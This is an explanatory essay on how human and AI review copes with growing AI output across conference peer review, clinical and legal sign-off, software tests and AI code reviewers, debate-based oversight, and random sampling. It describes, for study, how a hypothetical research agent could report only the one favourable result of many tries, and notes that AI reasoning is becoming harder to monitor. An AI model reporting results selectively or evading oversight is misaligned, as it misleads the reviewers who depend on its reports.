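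References should be among the easiest things to check, because a program can look them up in a database. This made it possible for ICLR to check the references in every 2026 submission, but the program also flagged references to real papers, such as ones whose titles the authors had translated into English. People still had a good deal of work to do, since at least three of them examined each paper with flagged references before ICLR rejected it.

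Invented results are harder to find unless the authors leave a sign of them. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 ICLR 2027 submissions and 10 arXiv papers found in a search for such signs. In one, notes on five tables described all the values as "simulated placeholder results" to be replaced with real ones. Others had blanks or "TBD" where results belonged. Shah cautions that these notes do not prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive. But they show that some authors submitted papers without reading them carefully, and reviewers would not have had this clue if the authors had deleted the notes.

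### How reliable human and AI reviewers are

NeurIPS has twice tested the consistency of its decisions by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 26% of the papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5%, so the real ones did only somewhat better than chance. In both years, one committee rejected about half or more of the papers that the other accepted. The conference grew more than fivefold between the two tests without becoming less consistent, so more submissions don't necessarily make decisions more arbitrary.

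Some of this disagreement is about taste, since competent people can differ on whether a correct paper is important. A planted error is a better test of whether reviewers notice mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a flaw the researchers had inserted. That implies a *d* of about 1%, compared with 60% in the earlier illustration. Reviewers may do better on other kinds of error, but it would be unwise to assume that peer review caught most mistakes before AI arrived.

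GPT-4, a 2023 model, could find some of the inserted flaws. AI reviewers may therefore already have a higher *d* than people for certain errors, but they also raise many false alarms. Jiaxin Pei, a researcher quoted by 机器之心, complains that they cannot tell a limitation from a fatal problem. A model can list a hundred limitations of even the best papers in history. One suggested test is whether fixing the problem would change the paper's main conclusion.

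AI reviewers are not perfectly consistent either. Voss reports that in a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews, the most consistent model gave the same score in all ten attempts for 56.5% of papers. Ten identical scores is a demanding standard. If all papers were equally hard to score, a model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would produce about the same result. A model could also be perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

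ICML randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to each of its two policies, so their effects can be compared. It accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the looser policy, with almost identical scores. Reviews under the looser policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better. These results are reassuring about the looser policy, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if AI did the judging. Many reviewers ignored the ban, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted to at least one use that policy prohibited. Two groups can also accept the same share of papers while choosing different ones.

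### Papers by autonomous research agents

An autonomous research agent chooses its own next steps in at least one part of a research project, and some agents go from an idea to a finished paper. These agents increase the number of papers and also make each one harder to judge. Suppose an agent tries 20 useless variations of a method, each with a 5% chance of looking like an improvement. The chance that at least one looks like an improvement is 64%. If the agent writes a paper about only that one, a reviewer can't tell that it tried the other 19.

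A reviewer of an AI agent's paper would need a record of everything the agent tried. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what the makers of 24 research systems released. Code was available for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported a way to check that a result was new. The sample is small, and the raters agreed less about novelty checks than about which files were available.

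Nine of the systems could repeatedly act on their own results without human direction. Seven of them mainly reran experiments mechanically, and the only validation for an eighth is its makers' account. The only one with outside validation during its work predates large language models.

Adding a human supervisor does not necessarily solve this problem. Ding and colleagues rank the ways of verifying a result and put human judgment in the bottom group with the opinions of AI models, below formal proofs, executable tests and physical experiments. An assurance that a person supervised an agent is therefore weak evidence that its results are correct, unless someone has measured how often such supervisors catch its errors. The planted-flaw experiment suggests that they could catch very few.

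### Caps, penalties and AI assistance

ICLR 2027 limits each author to 20 submissions. Authors who have never published at a major conference in the field may submit only one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors. If an author exceeds either limit, ICLR rejects their papers at random, without review, until they comply.

These limits would have removed few papers in 2026. Less than 0.2% of authors had more than 20 submissions. Papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors made up 20% of submissions, and about 40% of those had authors with more than one such paper. A limit of one would therefore have cut submissions by less than 8%. The reduction may be larger in 2027, since ICLR expected many more papers of this kind, but nobody has measured it yet. The limit of one also gives newcomers a reason to offer authorship to a qualified reviewer who contributed nothing.

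Other rules punish carelessness. NeurIPS rejected 11 papers in 2025 because one of their authors had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. ICLR 2027 reviewers who use AI to write any part of a review must submit their own earlier assessment and their full exchange with the model. arXiv now suspends authors for a year if their paper contains obvious unchecked AI output. Its scientific director says this requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026). These rules should deter people from submitting text they haven't read, but careful cheats can remove the evidence.

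There is better evidence for AI feedback on reviews. In a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, 27% of reviewers who received automated comments revised their drafts. Blinded judges found the revised reviews more informative. The feedback improves reviews, but reviewers still have to read the paper, so it does little to reduce their workload.

Authors can also get feedback before they submit. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from a trial at ICML. Of the responding authors with theoretical results, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% said it had prompted new experiments. Satisfied authors may have been more likely to respond, but even a few hundred repaired papers would spare reviewers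 some work.

Even if AI eventually checks papers for errors, people will still have to choose which ones deserve attention. Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, quoted at length in marketdesigner's *Could A.I. be good for scientists but bad for science?* (2026), consider this the main purpose of peer review. If ICLR received 60,000 submissions and kept its 2026 acceptance rate of 27%, it would accept about 16,000 papers. Reading only the abstracts of the accepted papers, at two minutes each, would take a researcher about 550 hours.

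## Medicine and law, where a professional must sign

Doctors and lawyers, unlike peer reviewers, who only give advice, have to answer for what they sign, including work an AI did for them. Ashoo, a physician, reports in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026) that the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". The Federation does so while conceding that the physician may be unable to explain how a system reached its recommendation. Lawyers in American federal courts have a similar duty under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By signing a filing, they certify that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments have support in the law.

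Because signatures are compulsory, professionals will keep signing even if they stop reviewing effectively. A software company that runs short of reviewers can merge changes without them, and its records will show which changes were not reviewed. A hospital that runs short will still have a doctor's signature on every note, so its approval rate would be 100% both before and after effective review ended.

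### A system more accurate than its reviewers

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revise their working diagnosis as the results arrive (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*).

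Microsoft's AI diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Suppose a physician has to approve the system's diagnoses in the hard cases and does so by making a separate diagnosis. Always using the physician's answer when the two disagree would reduce accuracy from 83% to 36%.

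But the system is still wrong in about one hard case in six, so a good reviewer would be valuable. By the earlier condition, a reviewer who caught and corrected 60% of its errors would improve on it as long as they wrongly rejected no more than about 12% of its correct diagnoses. The study doesn't show whether physicians can review this well, because they diagnosed the cases themselves instead of reviewing the system's answers. Recognising a wrong diagnosis may be easier than finding the right one, for example when a blood test can rule it out.

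The physicians were also generalists working alone, and in practice they would refer many of these cases to specialists. Microsoft next plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, comparing the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study will measure how often the system and physicians disagree, but measuring how many of the system's errors physicians catch would require showing them its answers.

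### Doctors who see wrong advice

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a randomised study in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that clinicians made with AI help. Forty clinicians examined 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with AI and once without, with a two-week break between. With AI they made 290 errors in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician had answered correctly without it. The full results are more encouraging than that figure suggests, because in another 833 readings, clinicians who had been wrong on their own gave the right answer after seeing the AI's correct one.

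The published results imply this breakdown of the readings made with AI help:

| | Clinician's final answer right | Clinician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| **AI wrong** | 6.1% | 3.0% |

The AI alone was right about 91% of the time and the clinicians alone 87%, but together they reached 96%. The clinicians avoided about two-thirds of the AI's errors and rejected fewer than 1% of its correct answers. Without AI, they had been right on 77% of the scans the AI got wrong, so seeing its wrong advice lowered their accuracy on those scans by about ten percentage points. All those interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

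These errors were easier to catch because the clinicians could look at the scan itself, the display showed how confident the AI was, and the researchers had shown the clinicians examples of its mistakes. The researchers also simulated hiding the AI's answer when it was more likely to mislead the clinicians than to correct them, and estimated that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7%.

Clinicians did much worse when they had to find false statements in fluent text. In a study Ashoo describes, junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They did no better when more was at stake for the patient.

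Training may not help much either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice given to one group. That group scored 76%, and the group with error-free advice scored 90%, according to Ashoo. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. If those who didn't consult it scored the same in both groups, the errors lowered the others' scores by about 20 points.

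Explanations from the AI have not solved the problem. In a 2023 study described in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations to those predictions did not make a statistically significant difference, with accuracy at 63.9%. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that wrong advice harmed radiologists' performance at every level of expertise.

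Doctors can also trust an AI too little. In two experiments with prostate scans, radiologists did better with an AI's help than on their own, but worse than the AI alone, because they rejected too many of its correct answers. Even when an AI helps doctors, requiring their approval can therefore raise or lower accuracy compared with using the AI alone.

### Notes and messages

Doctors also sign a lot of routine writing. AI scribes listen to consultations and draft notes for patients' records. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an analysis of 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes, which found that 1.47% were invented and that 44% of those could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If such serious errors fall at random, a 12-sentence note has about a one in 13 chance of containing one, and a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would have one or two to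 catch each day.

The time needed to catch errors in an AI draft depends on whether checking means reading the draft or editing it. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that reading 248 AI drafts would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds each, compared with 17.4 hours to type the final notes. Doctors also added 18,140 words to the drafts, which would take nearly six hours to type at the same speed. In the simulations covered by *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At 20 patients a day, editing would take an hour and a half, compared with 15 minutes for reading alone.

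Many doctors seem to do much less. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9% of the AI's words and left 14.9% of 960 notes exactly as drafted. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. Some of the untouched notes were presumably correct, and writing style explains some of the range, but the physicians probably did not all check equally closely.

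Careful review can work well for notes. According to *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But an invented symptom can be harder to spot than a misheard word, which often looks odd, because it can fit the rest of the note. Omissions are harder still because the doctor has to remember what is missing. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of AI scribes in use have measured time and workload but not whether clinicians catch the errors.

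Clinicians who don't much like an AI's draft reply to a patient often rewrite most of it. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a Dutch study, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages. They started from the AI's draft in 58% of cases, but only a quarter of all the messages kept more than a tenth of its text. Rewriting this much is clearly substantive review, but it also removes much of the benefit of having a draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that time savings from such drafts were inconsistent. As drafts improve, clinicians will have less reason to change them, so an unedited message will be weaker evidence that nobody read it.

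### Invented citations and weak arguments

The best-known failure of professional sign-off in law is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. A lawyer used ChatGPT for research and cited court decisions it had invented. A colleague signed the filing without checking them. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Such filings have since become common. A public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin grew from little more than a hundred court decisions about AI-invented material in May 2025 to several hundred by the end of that year. Many of these cases involved people representing themselves, so no professional had signed the filings. The database omits invented citations that courts did not notice.

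Penalties have also grown. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), about 9 of the 27 citations in a brief were wrong in some way, and at least two cited cases did not exist. The court-appointed official had found the brief persuasive until he looked up the citations. He ordered the law firms to pay about $31,000. Later that year, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring lawyers and removed three lawyers from the case.

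Ashoo divides the review of an AI's medical answer into steps that also suit a legal brief. The reviewer checks first that the sources exist and contain what the AI claims, then that the AI has interpreted them correctly, and finally that its conclusion follows from them and fits the case.

A lawyer can quickly check whether a cited case exists. If looking up a citation in a legal database takes a minute, checking 27 takes less than half an hour, and software can do it faster. Reading the decisions takes much longer. At an illustrative 20 minutes each, 27 would take nine hours.

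A reviewer can do all this reading and still miss a weak argument. Suppose a brief argues that an employee can sue over a late bonus, and cites a real decision that allowed a claim for late wages. The quotation is accurate and the case is still good law. But whether a bonus counts as wages may depend on other decisions that the brief omits. To find that weakness, the reviewer has to search for the omitted decisions, and can't look up in a database whether the search is complete.

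The outcome is not a reliable check either, because the better argument can lose. Court cases have a second safeguard, since the opposing lawyers are paid to find weaknesses. A contract or a letter of advice often has no such opponent, and a flaw may go unnoticed until a dispute years later.

### Samples in document review

Lawyers already accept that nobody will read every document in a large lawsuit, where each side may have to search millions of emails and files for relevant ones. Lawyers label some documents, software learns from the labels and sorts the rest, and the lawyers then test a random sample of the documents it rejected. A federal judge in New York approved this kind of computer-assisted review in 2012.

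Suppose the software sorts a million documents and selects 100,000, of which lawyers confirm 80,000 as relevant. They then read 1,500 of the 900,000 rejected documents and find 15 relevant ones. This suggests that about 9,000 relevant documents remain in the rejected pile, so the search found roughly 90% of the relevant documents. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is between about 84% and 94%. At a minute per document, the sample takes 25 hours to read, while the whole rejected pile would take 15,000.

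The lawyer who signs for the search is therefore vouching for a process. That is reasonable when missing some relevant documents does limited harm. But the sample does not show which documents the software missed, so it offers little protection if a single document could decide the case. Confidential communications between lawyer and client need separate checks because releasing even one can do serious damage.

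### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act covers the abilities of the people who oversee high-risk systems as well as the systems' design. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority and support.

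These duties do not apply yet. Bauer explains that an amending regulation postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit, education and the administration of justice. For AI in products covered by Annex I, which generally includes medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The justice category covers tools that help courts research and apply the law, not a private lawyer's drafting assistant, so professional rules such as Rule 11 will remain more important for most lawyers.

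Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that regulators will struggle to verify these abilities. They can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person would recognise a wrong output. The ability may also fade as the system improves, because the overseer gets less practice at catching errors.

A provider could instead promise compensation if its oversight fails. But if a client can prove only half of the failures, the payment must be at least twice the loss for the client to break even on average. Courts may refuse to enforce a payment that large, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the preservation of human expertise as a reason to allow it.

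### Protection or blame

The case for compulsory sign-off is that it gives someone the power to refuse a bad output and a reason to do so. The knee-scan study shows that such a person can catch many errors. An injured patient or client also has somebody to hold responsible. And the requirement stops a hospital from dropping checks that benefit patients but don't pay for themselves.

The counterargument is that a legal duty to review does not make anyone able to do it. *Beyond Automation* argues that clinicians cannot meaningfully supervise a system without enough knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge it. Clinicians who lack these can become "procedural confirmers" of the machine's output. If a junior doctor can detect only one in six false statements, making that doctor liable for the rest mainly changes who pays for the harm.

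Liability can make review less independent. A doctor who expects more blame for overruling a correct AI than for following a wrong one has good reason to agree with the AI. AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) reports that whether radiologists using AI read the images once or twice can influence how jurors assign responsibility for an error. Hospitals therefore have an incentive to require a second reading, but a record of that reading does not show how carefully the radiologist looked.

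The blame argument is weak for invented citations, since any lawyer can look up a case, and penalties should encourage more lawyers to do it. It is much stronger for a diagnosis that the doctor cannot test independently, or for notes that arrive faster than anyone could check them. In those cases the employer usually chose the system and set the workload. If the employer shared the liability, it would have a reason to allow more time for review or use the system less.

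## Machine checks and AI reviewers

Making people liable for an output gives them no extra time to examine it. Organisations short of review capacity therefore try to reduce how much people have to examine, either by running machine checks or by having another AI read the output first. Most measurements of how well this works come from software development.

### What a machine check guarantees

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A passing test shows that the program works on that input. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Programmers therefore test the cases they think of, and perhaps some random ones.

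Static analysis examines code without running it. Some analysers look for suspicious patterns, such as a program that opens a file and never closes it. They miss some faults and flag some correct code. Stricter ones, such as the checks in Rust's compiler, rule out a whole class of error in ordinary code, but they reject some programs that would work.

Formal verification proves that a program meets a mathematical specification on every possible input, and it has a good record. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues fed random programs to widely used compilers and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. In about six years of processor time, they found no wrong translations in the verified part of CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. The obstacle used to be the labour required. The 2009 proof for seL4, the 8,700-line core of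 an operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI agents that can formalise a famous theorem in days may remove much of that labour.

| Check | What passing establishes | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The program gives the expected result on that input | Whether the expected result is right, and which inputs matter |
| Static analysis | The analyser found none of the faults it looks for | Which other faults matter, and which warnings are real |
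| Formal verification | The program meets its specification on every input | Whether the specification and its assumptions are right |

Suppose a bank specifies that its payment program must never take an account below zero. A program that refuses every payment meets this specification. If the bank adds that the program must pay whenever there is enough money, a program that pays twice when a customer clicks twice might still pass, unless someone thinks of that case and adds a rule against it.

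A proof also depends on assumptions about things it does not cover, such as how the operating system behaves. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three formally verified systems, caused by wrong assumptions of this kind.

Many software faults break a rule that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these logic bugs and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. A crash is a bad sign in any program, but shop software that applies a discount twice appears to run normally. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best.

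### Passing tests and satisfying a maintainer

METR (2026) measured how often project maintainers would reject AI-written code that passes automated tests. It paid four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the automated tests of a popular benchmark. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR used that figure as the baseline for the AI's results. Even against that baseline, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

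Unlike human contributors, the agents could not respond to the maintainers' comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. An earlier comparison by METR (2025), on larger changes, also suggested that automatic scoring overestimates how useful agents are. The size of the overestimate has probably changed since then.

A more recent benchmark, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), is meant to account for what maintainers want. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task, which included writing criteria for a change they would merge. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. In October, the best model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

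Some of the criteria test for thoroughness. If a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a similar part, a thorough agent fixes both. A test based only on the user's report would pass an agent that fixed only the reported bug. However, FrontierCode's standard may be higher than ordinary maintainers' standards. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because Cognition's audits found cases the original had missed.

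### How many faults AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer reads a code change and comments on it, much as a colleague would. Researchers can measure how many bugs it catches by giving it old changes known to have introduced one.

Published catch rates range from 8% to 72%. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 174 changes to Python projects, and the best found about a third of the known bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful, so a team that judged it by its comments would have overestimated how many bugs it caught.

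In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. In its five most important comments on each change, Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the known bugs, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

The two studies agree more closely than these figures suggest. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' collection before the change was merged, and these were easier to catch. People found the other half only after merging, like the bugs in *CR-Bench-v2*. Both studies tested GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model. It caught 33.4% of the bugs found after merging in one study and 33.7% in the other, while Opus 5 caught 64.2%. So most of the difference between the studies' figures seems to come from better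 models.

Results were worse on code from two large private repositories, where detection fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. To find the rest, a reviewer had to know something about the wider system or run the program. The agents seldom ran anything, and they sometimes relied on a misleading description of the change. They also did worse on large changes, which are the ones people most want help with.

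Anthropic tested its AI reviewer on past failures and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier outages. This is a hard test because all of these bugs had passed the checks in place at the time. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three changes that made its programming agent worse. One, meant to reduce computation, had a bug that made Claude lose track of its earlier reasoning. The bug got through human review, automated review, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's staff. When Anthropic later ran its reviewer on the faulty changes with a newer model, Opus 4.7, the reviewer found the bug. Tests like these don't measure how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on ordinary changes.

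### False alarms and extra work

Nobody has a good estimate of how often AI code reviewers raise false alarms. Yang and colleagues recorded only whether a review mentioned the known bug, so the other comments could have identified real bugs or been nonsense. For bugs found after merging, Opus 5 wrote an average of 6.8 comments per change and Opus 4.8 wrote 2.8. When the top ten comments are counted, Opus 5 caught 1.4 times as many known bugs as Opus 4.8 but wrote 2.4 times as many comments. If an engineer needs two minutes to check each comment, the average Opus 5 review takes nearly 14 minutes.

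Anthropic reports that its own engineers mark less than 1% of findings from its Code Review product as incorrect (ITPro, *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*). The true share of incorrect findings is probably higher, since an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it. The share of changes that get substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced Code Review. A review costs $15 to $25, which would buy 9 to 15 minutes of an expert's time at an illustrative $100 an hour.

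Results from public projects are less encouraging. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45% of agent-written changes that only review tools had commented on, compared with 68% of those that only people had commented on. They also searched the tools' comments on 98 abandoned changes for keywords about serious problems. For 12 of the 13 tools, on average, fewer than 60% of comments contained any of these keywords. They suspect that noisy comments contribute to abandonment. But people may not have commented on these changes because nobody wanted them, and a keyword search can miss useful comments.

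A vendor's results on artificial bugs are not much of a guide to performance on real ones either. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls if a reviewer misses faults or raises false alarms. The models scored 0.847 on artificial changes and 0.066 on real ones.

Even a helpful AI reviewer can leave people with more to do. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compares maintainers who adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer with others who had not yet adopted it. Adopters reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each. Changes from human contributors merged slightly faster when Copilot had reviewed them, but changes from automated accounts merged more slowly. Human contributors submitted more at first and then fell back, while submissions from automated accounts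 kept rising. In the crossover formula, the tool may have slightly reduced the time per item, but *G* also grew.

### When the writer and the checker make the same mistakes

Suppose a programmer could introduce 100 different faults into a piece of software. The AI that writes it avoids 90 and introduces the other 10. A second AI, which misses 10% of faults, then checks the code. If its mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, it misses one of the 10, so 1% of the possible faults remain. If it misses five of the 10, 5% remain.

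The checker's overall miss rate could be 10% in both cases. In the second, it misses 5 of the writer's 10 faults and would miss 5 of the other 90. A company that tested it on a random selection of the 100 faults would conclude it catches 90%, but in use it would catch only half of the writer's faults. Adding two more checkers with the same weakness would not reduce the 5% of faults that get through.

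These are *correlated errors*, mistakes that the producer of an output and its checker tend to make on the same items. Yang and colleagues' results make it possible to measure them between people and an AI:

| | Opus 5 caught the bug | Opus 5 missed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| **Human reviewers caught it** | 398 | 102 |
| **Human reviewers missed it** | 321 | 179 |

The model missed 20% of the bugs that people had caught and 36% of those that people had missed. Together, people and the model caught 82.1% of the 1,000 bugs and missed the other 179. If their errors were unrelated, both would have missed the same bug in about 140 cases, and the correlation is fairly mild. But the collection can't include bugs that nobody has ever found, so the real overlap between their misses may be larger.

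AI models probably have more in common with each other than with people. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of several hundred models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that AI judges favour models that resemble them.

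Catalini and colleagues expect this to give false confidence to companies that use AI to verify AI. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, describes Claude as the primary creator and reviewer of Anthropic's code. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer who blogs as paddo (2026) checked personal logs of 51 changes that Claude had passed and a different model had then reviewed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. This is a small sample from one person, and a second review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs.

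Running several reviewers is also an expensive way to catch more errors. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, using multiple agents improved detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. Encouraging a single agent to explore more improved detection by up to 5.8% and added 10% to the cost. An organisation with money for a second check would probably do better with one that fails in different ways from the first, such as running the program or asking someone who knows how customers use it.

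### AI that helps a person judge

An AI can also help a person reach a verdict instead of delivering one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue for different answers while a judge picks the winner. A judge who couldn't check the whole argument might still settle the one step that the debaters dispute. In a toy experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time with random pixels and 89% of the time when the debaters chose them.

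Debate later helped human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judges answered questions about stories they had not read, while the debaters could read and quote them. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. This setting favours debate because a true quotation can settle the question. Kenton and colleagues found mixed results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) on tasks such as mathematics, where the debaters had no hidden text to quote.

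A dishonest debater can also make a long argument with a mistake that neither side can locate, even if the honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proves that a modified debate avoids this problem, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in how likely each step is. The proof assumes idealised debaters, and real arguments may not meet the condition.

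Critiques are simpler, since one model lists what is wrong with an output. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. In *CR-Bench-v2*, having a model criticise and revise its own review raised the catch rate for all four models tested, by 3 to 13 percentage points.

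It is less clear that critiques help a busy expert. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which experienced developers who received AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The reviews seem to have drawn their attention to the issues the AI had flagged. Reviewers might instead read a model's reasoning to see how it reached an answer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) indicates that written reasoning is becoming less dependable for this purpose.

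The remaining method is to break a task into parts small enough to check. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI trained a model to summarise short passages and then to summarise the summaries. A person could judge each step without reading the whole book. The model's book summaries matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books.

Splitting up a task makes some faults harder to see. If one part of a program reports prices in cents and another expects euros, a reviewer who looks at either part alone will find nothing wrong. Yang and colleagues found that the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines. In mathematics, Lean checks that the parts of a proof fit together, but most software has no equivalent, so someone has to review the connections as well as the parts.

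Rougher versions of some of these ideas are now in daily use. According to paddo, several agents on Anthropic's Claude Code team look for bugs in each change, other agents vote on every finding, and the author sees only the findings that survive the vote. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, says the team wants to spend as little human time on review as it can without causing more reverts or incidents. From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled and the share the team reverted fell by over 40%. This is the best sign so far that AI review can work at scale, although the revert rate is a poor measure of faults that take months to appear.

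Review can also continue for many rounds without focusing on the change itself. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

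## Rationing and preserving human attention

An organisation that can't review everything has to choose what its experts look at. Choosing at random is the simplest method, and the only one that lets the organisation estimate how often unreviewed outputs are faulty.

### What a random sample can show

If a fraction *p* of outputs is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs are all sound is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So if reviewers find no faults in *n* randomly chosen outputs, they can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*, or about 1% when *n* is 300.

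The total number of outputs doesn't affect how well a sample measures the fault rate, provided the total is much larger than the sample. A company that reads 300 outputs a month learns the same amount about its fault rate whether it produces 30,000 or 3 million, even though the share checked by humans falls from 1% to 0.01%. It can therefore keep measuring its fault rate long after it has crossed both thresholds.

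Stricter claims soon require more review than is feasible. Showing that an error rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million reviewed items with no errors. At ten minutes each, 300 items take 50 hours to review, and 3 million take about 250 working years.

The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every fault in the sample. If they catch only 60%, finding no faults in 300 items supports only the claim that the fault rate is below 1.7%. Reviewers may also get worse as faults become rarer. Naito cites research in which human inspectors disproportionately missed rare targets. Naito also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

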